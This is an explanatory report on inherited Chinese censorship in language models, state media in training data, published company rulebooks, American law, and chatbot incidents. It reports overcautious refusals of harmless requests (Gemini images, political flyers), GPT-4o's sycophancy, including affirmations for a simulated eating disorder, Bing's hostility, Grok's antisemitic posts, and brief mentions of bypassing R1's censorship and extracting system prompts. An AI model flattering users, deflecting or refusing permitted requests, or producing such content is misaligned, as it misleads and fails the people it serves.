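A downloaded model comes without the Chinese provider's filters, so it can be much less restricted than the version the provider hosts. *R1dacted* tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on the 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored. A downloaded copy clearly refused only 13 of them, while Alibaba's web version was much stricter.

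R1's restrictions remain in downloaded copies. General caution is unlikely to explain them, because the test excluded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. In 97% of the censored replies, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had always belonged to China and gave no history. The other 3% were open refusals.

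The researchers had kept only prompts that R1 censored, so to measure its overall strictness they asked 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics. However, it showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. A foreign company that uses R1 only for such tasks may never notice the restrictions.

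*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) traces a similar sensitivity in Qwen2.5 to post-training. The researchers adjusted the version of the model from before post-training until its internal activity on harmless text matched the finished chatbot's, then looked for topics on which the two still differed. Sensitive Chinese political topics stood out most in Qwen2.5, but not in Llama 2. The test measures internal activity, so it does not show how Qwen would answer or why Alibaba trained it this way.

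Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, does not always pass on the original model's restrictions. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it made this way, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. These six models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of their answers to the 10,030 prompts, possibly because the examples contained very few censored replies.

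Training on a small number of censored replies can pass censorship from one model to another. *R1dacted* reports an experiment in which a small Qwen model was trained on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other prompts about Taiwan, and it censored more of its answers on other sensitive Chinese topics. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the change.

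The low rates for DeepSeek's distilled models also depend on which questions are asked. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for topics that a model would refuse, and found that the largest distilled model, which is based on Llama, did censor criticism of the Communist Party.

### Japanese products built on Qwen

Many Japanese companies build their models on Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted 19 open-weight models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. Users had downloaded them about 133,500 times by early August.

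Ito and Takaguchi tested four of the Qwen-based models, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They used 300 questions on subversion, national security and separatism from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University developed to match the national safety requirements. They searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or a reservation, such as "As an AI language model".

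| Models | Number tested | Average share refused or answered with a reservation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% and 67.0% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% and 35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0% and 21.3% |

These rates alone are weak evidence that the Japanese models inherited Chinese restrictions. A cautious developer anywhere might want a model to refuse many of the questions, such as how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B refused more than a fifth of the questions, a higher share than three of the four Japanese models.

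The wording of some answers is stronger evidence of Chinese political controls, because a Japanese company is unlikely to have added it. One Japanese model called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Another cited China's constitution and described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China.

The other two Japanese models produced no refusals or reservations, and Ito and Takaguchi found much less of the Chinese political character when they read the answers. All four models had received further training on Japanese text, so this training does not explain why that character weakened in only two of them. Because the questions and answers were in Chinese, the study does not show how often people who use these products in Japanese get such replies. It may also have missed fluent answers that gave the official Chinese view without any of the listed phrases.

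Official Chinese positions can appear in answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives developers access to many companies' models. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese statements in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Communist Party.

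Qwen and GLM did this much less often in English. On the ten most affected topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. An AI model scored the answers, and each model received each question only once per language. OpenRouter also passes requests to different hosts, which may add their own system prompts, so the models' training alone may not explain these results.

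### Attempts to retrain the restrictions away

In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. According to *R1dacted*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. Human and AI reviewers checked more than 1,000 examples for evasive or sanitised answers, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776* page.

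R1 1776 also did well on the 10,030 prompts from *R1dacted*, with no censored answers, but some of its answers were wrong. One described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which he was not. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored ones they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its restrictions. One AI judge found the original model's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases and another in 58.2%. Retraining may therefore have made the model somewhat less accurate, but AI judges make mistakes, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with a technique of their own.

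Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The full-precision model stayed uncensored, but a compressed copy again gave refusals that followed the Party line. The compression method, called quantization, saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely. A company that wants to run an "uncensored" model therefore has to test the exact copy it will use. The result also suggests that retraining had suppressed the censorship without completely erasing it.

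Other developers have tried to find and remove the parameters most closely linked to censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that the resulting models answered political questions without refusing and largely kept their benchmark scores. It concludes that R1's restrictions can be removed, but not cleanly.

### Chinese state media in Western models

A company that avoids Chinese models can still pass on Chinese state messages through its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues present six studies of this in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and the other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

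The researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web. They counted a match when two texts shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a third. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

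Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer that excluded the obvious state websites would still collect most of this text.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in five GPT and Claude models. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. The models did so for 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included this material, although perhaps only in copies or quotations.

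To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, which they chose because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on government-scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web text. All copies then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time.

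After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The model without extra Chinese text said that China is an autocracy, as did the copy trained on general web text. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

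The experiment shows that state-scripted news can influence a model, but it does not measure how much such news has influenced commercial models. Llama was trained on the new articles last, and later training text tends to influence a model more. In commercial training, such articles are mixed with a vast amount of other material.

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by asking them the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that reviewers could not tell which language each question had been in. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, but found no clear difference on questions about other subjects. When AI models judged the answers, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions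 real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

Waight and colleagues repeated several of the tests with models current in 2026 and published the results on a companion website. The newer models completed the state phrases far more often, and all of them still answered more favourably in Chinese than in English.

People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably even without state influence, which could also explain the difference between languages. A comparison of 37 countries makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in its main language than in English if the country had little press freedom, but the difference was small or reversed in countries with a free press. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

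State media may matter even more in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The dataset covers outlets from many governments, so some of this text may not come from Chinese state media.

A Western company can thus pass on state influence without choosing to or noticing it. Chinese providers know they have to enforce political limits, but an American developer that tests its chatbot mainly in English may miss the slant in its Chinese answers. The effect is still much weaker than in a Chinese model. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts.

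All of these studies measured what models write, and none measured whether reading the answers changed anyone's beliefs. Waight and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written text persuaded people, but it is an inference that these answers do so too. Ito and Takaguchi call the Japanese models a possible "ideological export" but did not study the models' users.

American models can also apply another country's speech limits to people outside it. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, describes tests by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. From Australia, the Board asked ten models, most of them American, for material criticising political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer ones.

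Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so a developer can avoid this behaviour. Some models referred to local laws when they refused, so the cause may be too much caution about those laws rather than state media in training data.

### Few rules in importing countries apply

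Japan's government has supported the use of Chinese models without drawing much attention to their origin. Projects run by its economy ministry and a national research agency have registered some of the Qwen-based models as "domestic base models". Ito and Takaguchi advise caution with this label, but they mention no Japanese rule requiring companies to test for inherited political limits or disclose them to customers.

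The European Union's rules come closer to exposing Chinese controls in chatbots. Developers that follow its code of practice must report intended refusals, but they cannot report behaviour that their models have inherited without their knowledge. The AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, which might name a state news site but would hardly reveal the many copies of state articles on other websites. In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to check for inherited behaviour or copied state articles.

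Action against a Chinese provider's own service does not keep Chinese political controls out of chatbots abroad either. Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek over personal data, and other companies could still run their own copies of DeepSeek's models.

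## How companies write and enforce their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution.

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it groups the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now need values to guide them when they encounter situations their instructions do not address.

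Anthropic released its constitution in January 2026. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes it as an 84-page document meant to instil "good judgment" rather than set out a list of rules. The 2023 version it replaced was such a list. Anthropic took its principles from sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026).

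OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, so that staff, users and critics can argue about how its models should behave, while Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and warns that it may read strangely to anyone else.

### From document to behaviour

Each company turns its document into training material in its own way. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, dates from 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and revises it, and Anthropic trains the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Anthropic trains a scoring model on those choices and rewards high-scoring answers in further training. People still give feedback, but they no longer have to judge every answer.

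In deliberative alignment, one of several methods OpenAI uses, a model writes practice answers with the relevant rules included in its input. A second model discards the answers that break the rules. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining answers with the rules removed from the input, so it has to learn to recall them.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives good and bad answers to sample questions, including "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" The good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors the subject. One bad answer is "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope," the same sentence DeepSeek shows when it deletes a reply. The other describes the square's monuments and leaves out 1989. OpenAI therefore counts both open refusal and deflection as failures, and a grader can apply the same standard to questions that aren't in the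 Spec.

A trained model's behaviour still differs from the company's written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects to reach within three months, so training may lag behind. Training can also teach something that contradicts a rule, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then respond differently to an unfamiliar request.

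Companies add a system prompt and a usage policy after training. The usage policy sets rules for customers, and the company enforces it by watching for violations and acting against accounts. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, tightens the rules on election targeting, surveillance, weapons software and AI-controlled hardware, and bans sustained, pointless cruelty towards Claude. Claude can end a conversation in response to such cruelty, but Anthropic has not published how often this happens.

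In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft AI code of conduct that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and expected a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore shows Microsoft's intentions but is not yet evidence of how its models behave.

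### Political questions and who can override whom

Both companies want their models to be balanced on contested political questions unless someone asks for something else. Under the 2025 Spec, a model asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy should give the best arguments on each side, with space allotted according to how widely each is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. The model should not pretend to be neutral about slavery or genocide. If a user asks for an essay in favour of one side, the model should generally write it. The October 2026 version keeps objectivity as a default, but Newsroom America notes that the user or developer must explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model may not guess a user's political views and agree with them.

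Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise seem fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on heated issues to itself, as professionals who deal with the public tend to do. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

The companies differ more on authority. OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels:

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
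|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person in the conversation, or a default in the Spec | The developer; the user too, if it is a default |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Developer or user, even by implication |

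Political objectivity is a default at the user level, so a developer can build a chatbot that argues against affirmative action, and its users may not know about the instruction. In its own ChatGPT, however, OpenAI has committed never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

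OpenAI promises that adapting its products to a country will not override the more important rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception matters for the comparison with China because it means a government could still change ChatGPT's answers by passing a law. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes that local laws require, so users should at least hear about them.

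Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the businesses it calls operators, and users. Claude is meant to trust them generally in that order, but the order is not strict, and operators cannot remove certain protections for users. Anthropic may issue more detailed guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, but these should never conflict with the constitution. Claude may decline a request from Anthropic that it considers seriously unethical, although it should not resist correction or shutdown.

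OpenAI gives its models less room for moral judgement. It argues that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what benefits society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action and the constitution as an attempt to form character, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Rules are easier for outsiders to test. A model with good judgement may cope better where no rule fits, but it is harder to show that any particular answer broke its developer's promise.

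xAI has taken a different approach by publishing Grok's system prompts. In one version from July 2025, the instructions for contested subjects were to look for sources from all sides and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. If a user tried to force a partisan answer, Grok could ignore the restriction, whereas OpenAI lets users ask for one. A published prompt has the advantage that readers can see the actual words the model receives. But it is short and does not show what the model learned in training, and readers have to trust that it is the version in use.

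### Who checks

The companies do most of the checking themselves. OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. By this measure its newer models follow the Spec better than its older ones, though OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. Anthropic promises to use the system card it publishes with each new model to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution.

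*SpecEval* (2025) independently tested whether models follow their developers' published rules, using 2,360 prompts on 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on advice in regulated fields, while OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without judging the user.

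These percentages show that a published rule was an unreliable guide to what a model would do. They do not rank the companies by good behaviour, because a company with less demanding rules can score higher. Both companies have since replaced the models and the rulebooks, so the gap between rules and behaviour may now be smaller or larger.

Anthropic has a separate test for political bias, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair sets the same task from opposite sides, such as arguing for the Democratic and then the Republican approach to healthcare. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. It also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.

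On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, a figure Osmonbekov was still citing in August 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) scored higher, while GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%) scored lower. Anthropic published the prompts and the grading method, so others can repeat the test. However, it chose the prompts itself and used a Claude model to grade the answers. The test also compares answers with each other rather than with the facts, so two equally misleading answers could pass.

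The test compares Democrats with Republicans, so it would not reveal uneven treatment of politics outside the United States. When the Oversight Board asked models for protest flyers, Claude Sonnet 4, a predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, wrote three of five criticising Japan's prime minister but none criticising Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five requests about the crown prince.

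OpenAI published its own bias test in October 2025. The company wanted ChatGPT to have no political bias "in any direction", but *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that OpenAI never defined bias. The test measured habits such as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. These are worth measuring, but a model could avoid all of them and still get its facts wrong.

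Outside experts also examine some models before release, mainly for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but their access depends on the company. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also did not have to follow the institute's advice. Chinese officials can block a launch, but they look mainly for forbidden content, so they are not necessarily better at judging whether a chatbot is honest.

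### Arguments over self-governance

Supporters of self-governance point to its speed. OpenAI revised the Spec on August 18, 2026, and again ten weeks later. The August revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle questions with false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). China's national standard, by comparison, took 21 months to go from first technical version to final text in force.

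A company can loosen its rules just as quickly. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is also voluntary, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies on the policy's web page that show what it changed, and it gave five weeks' notice of its new usage policy. These practices partly answer the objection, because critics can see that a rule has been removed and protest. But they do not help when a company leaves a change undocumented, and American law rarely requires a company to keep a promise it has withdrawn.

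The second advantage is variety. If companies make different decisions, users can choose between their chatbots, and one company's mistake does not affect every chatbot. OpenAI relies on this argument when it gives developers wide freedom, because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose business.

Letting each company set its own rules works better for political opinions than for protecting third parties. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts based on potentially harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. A fact-check had not found any of the claims to be true. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the claim without weakening it in 9.0% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.5%, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, in about 91%. A propagandist can choose the model that repeats such claims most often, so one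 company's caution does not protect the public much.

The same test shows how much a company's choices can change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5 relayed 13.2% of the claims, while its predecessor relayed about 3%. The newer model may be more useful for legitimate political work, since models that were more cautious about propaganda often refused harmless political posts too. Anthropic made this trade-off itself and did not have to explain it to a regulator.

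The third argument is that self-governance keeps the state out of political speech. An American company can let its chatbot call a president corrupt or describe a massacre by its own country's army, while DeepSeek's and Baidu's chatbots show what state control can look like. Critics reply that companies control speech too, because a few people at a few companies decide what counts as balanced for hundreds of millions of users. The conservative Washington Free Beacon raised this issue about Anthropic in October 2026, when it published Sibarium's profile of the ethicists who shape Claude's values.

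The companies respond that most of their political rules are defaults. A user who dislikes a balanced essay can ask for a one-sided one, whereas Chinese providers may not offer that choice on Taiwan. OpenAI also invites comments on the Spec and has asked the public where it disagrees with the latest version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). But most people never change a default, and OpenAI decides which comments to accept.

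Concerns about commercial pressure are harder to answer. One of the three goals in the introduction to OpenAI's Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, which gives it a reason to avoid controversy even where an honest answer would be controversial. OpenAI has committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or time spent in the app, but outsiders cannot check this from the answers alone.

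Companies can also face political pressure without any law. In January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration, OpenAI removed a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper for the American government. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) notes that the company still described objectivity as a key goal. The edit was to a lobbying document and probably did not change any chatbot's answers, but it shows that a company can easily drop a public commitment.

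### Free speech and liability in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution is the main reason Congress could not copy China's content rules. It generally bars the government from restricting speech because of its message, and protects most false statements and offensive opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social network's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on free-speech grounds.

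It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech. A company can argue that the Spec or the constitution expresses its editorial judgement, as a newspaper's style does, but nobody at the company wrote or approved the particular answer. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms that leave moderation decisions to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of the companion app Character.AI as protected speech. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Users also have a right to receive information, so a ban on certain answers could be unconstitutional even if the chatbot and its maker had no speech rights.

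Courts have not settled whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects chatbot providers from liability for what their chatbots write. The 1996 law generally protects websites from suits over material that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own text, which is a good argument against applying the law, but providers can reply that the chatbot works from other people's writing and the user's prompt.

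Without that protection, the injured person still has to prove a case. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it. ChatGPT also displayed warnings about errors, and the court found that OpenAI was not at fault. Its reasoning was close to the Hangzhou court's, so American and Chinese judges have treated false answers more alike than one would expect from the two countries' political rules.

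Uncertain liability may influence company rules more than any statute on content. A provider that might have to pay damages for bad medical or legal advice has good reason to make its chatbot cautious on those subjects, but it faces little legal risk when the chatbot gives an opinion on immigration.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put facts and scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The only such dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements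 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. The principles should by now be part of ordinary federal purchasing. A supplier can largely comply through disclosure, for example by providing its usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. If it breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, it can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

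The order's defenders argue that it does not regulate content, because the government is a customer and may decide what to buy. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about pensions has a legitimate interest in accurate, nonpartisan answers. The order advises restraint in regulating models on the private market, and a company that does not want federal contracts can ignore it.

Critics reply that the order is hard to reconcile with neutrality because it treats one side's ideas as the typical example of bias. They add that companies usually sell the government the same underlying model they sell to everyone else, so a change in training made to win a contract would also affect the public. The Supreme Court has limited such conditions before, holding in a 2013 case about groups fighting AIDS abroad that the government may not use funding to make recipients adopt its views outside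 the funded programme.

The order is state content regulation for the models agencies use, and it puts pressure on companies over their other models. It is much weaker than China's filing procedure, since companies don't need the government's approval to launch a chatbot and the penalty is mainly losing the government as a customer. A supplier could also meet the terms by using a separate system prompt for agencies, without changing its public product. It is unknown whether companies have changed their public models because of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic both published bias tests within four months of it, which is consistent with the order having influenced them, but both were already working on political neutrality before then.

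### Self-governance in China

Chinese companies also set limits that the state's published rules do not specify. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the new one is still far more capable of hacking.

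China's national standard contains no test for such skills, so Moonshot's decision resembles the voluntary safety measures of American companies. Officials may still have had some influence on it, since the CAC had praised MiniMax that summer for blocking attempts to write viruses.

Moonshot also had a practical reason to act during training. It published the model's parameters on November 4, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out Moonshot's filters and system prompt. Knowledge the model lacks will be absent from every copy until someone adds it through further training.

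## Chatbots that companies withdrew or retrained themselves

American companies have also taken chatbots offline or changed them within days, without an order from a regulator. They usually explained what had gone wrong, whereas Tencent gave no reasons when it removed BabyQ. Outsiders could rarely check the American companies' explanations.

### Tay, Bing and Gemini's images of people

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It was an American counterpart to XiaoBing, the bot that Tencent later removed from QQ. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and users soon found they could also make it repeat their words. Within hours it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

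Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in a blog post two days after Tay's launch. He wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay under many conditions but had overlooked a weakness that a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack. He did not say what the weakness was. Tay's design let strangers supply much of what it would say next, and a longer list of banned words would hardly have solved that. Microsoft never relaunched Tay.

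On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to a first group of testers. In long conversations, the chatbot could become hostile or declare love for the user, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an exchange in which it urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it also tended to copy the tone of the questions. On February 17, the company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day.

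Microsoft limited the length of conversations without changing the model itself. The limit helped because the problems mostly appeared late in a conversation, but it also cut short many harmless conversations. Microsoft began to relax it after four days.

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse groups when they asked for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers. It also refused some harmless requests, including some for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, pausing the feature about three weeks after launching it.

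Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, described two mistakes in a blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended. "Tuning" could mean training or hidden instructions that reworded users' requests, so the post does not make clear which of the two was at fault. President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" cites the episode without naming Google.

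### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version praised almost any idea, and users complained that it even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

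OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to the part of post-training that rewards some answers over others. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving fresher data and the chatbot's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

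An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user shares a weak business plan. An honest critique scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has the weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

honest: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

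Training favours the flattering answer over the honest one once *w*, the weight of user approval, exceeds 0.375. If *w* starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, either change alone still favours the honest answer, but together they raise *w* to 0.4, which is enough to favour flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch, and most of the results were good. Its standard test questions covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

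In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. The test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had skewed the training. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

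By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem from the complaints and its own monitoring. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after Sunday's change. In his copies, the earlier prompt instructed ChatGPT to match the user's tone, and the later one instructed it to avoid flattery. The earlier prompt may have made the flattery worse, but OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training.

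In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mainly blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account of May 2, comparing it to a good report on a computer outage. In that account, OpenAI admitted that it had failed to announce the update properly because it had expected the change to be subtle.

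OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. It would let deception, unreliability or personality problems block a release, even if the only evidence was an imperfect measure or a tester's impression. It would also give some updates to volunteers first and explain the known limitations of even small ones.

The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no release test to enforce that rule. Users noticed the violation within two days, but a regulator could not have found it by reading only the Spec.

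### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok answers users publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation.

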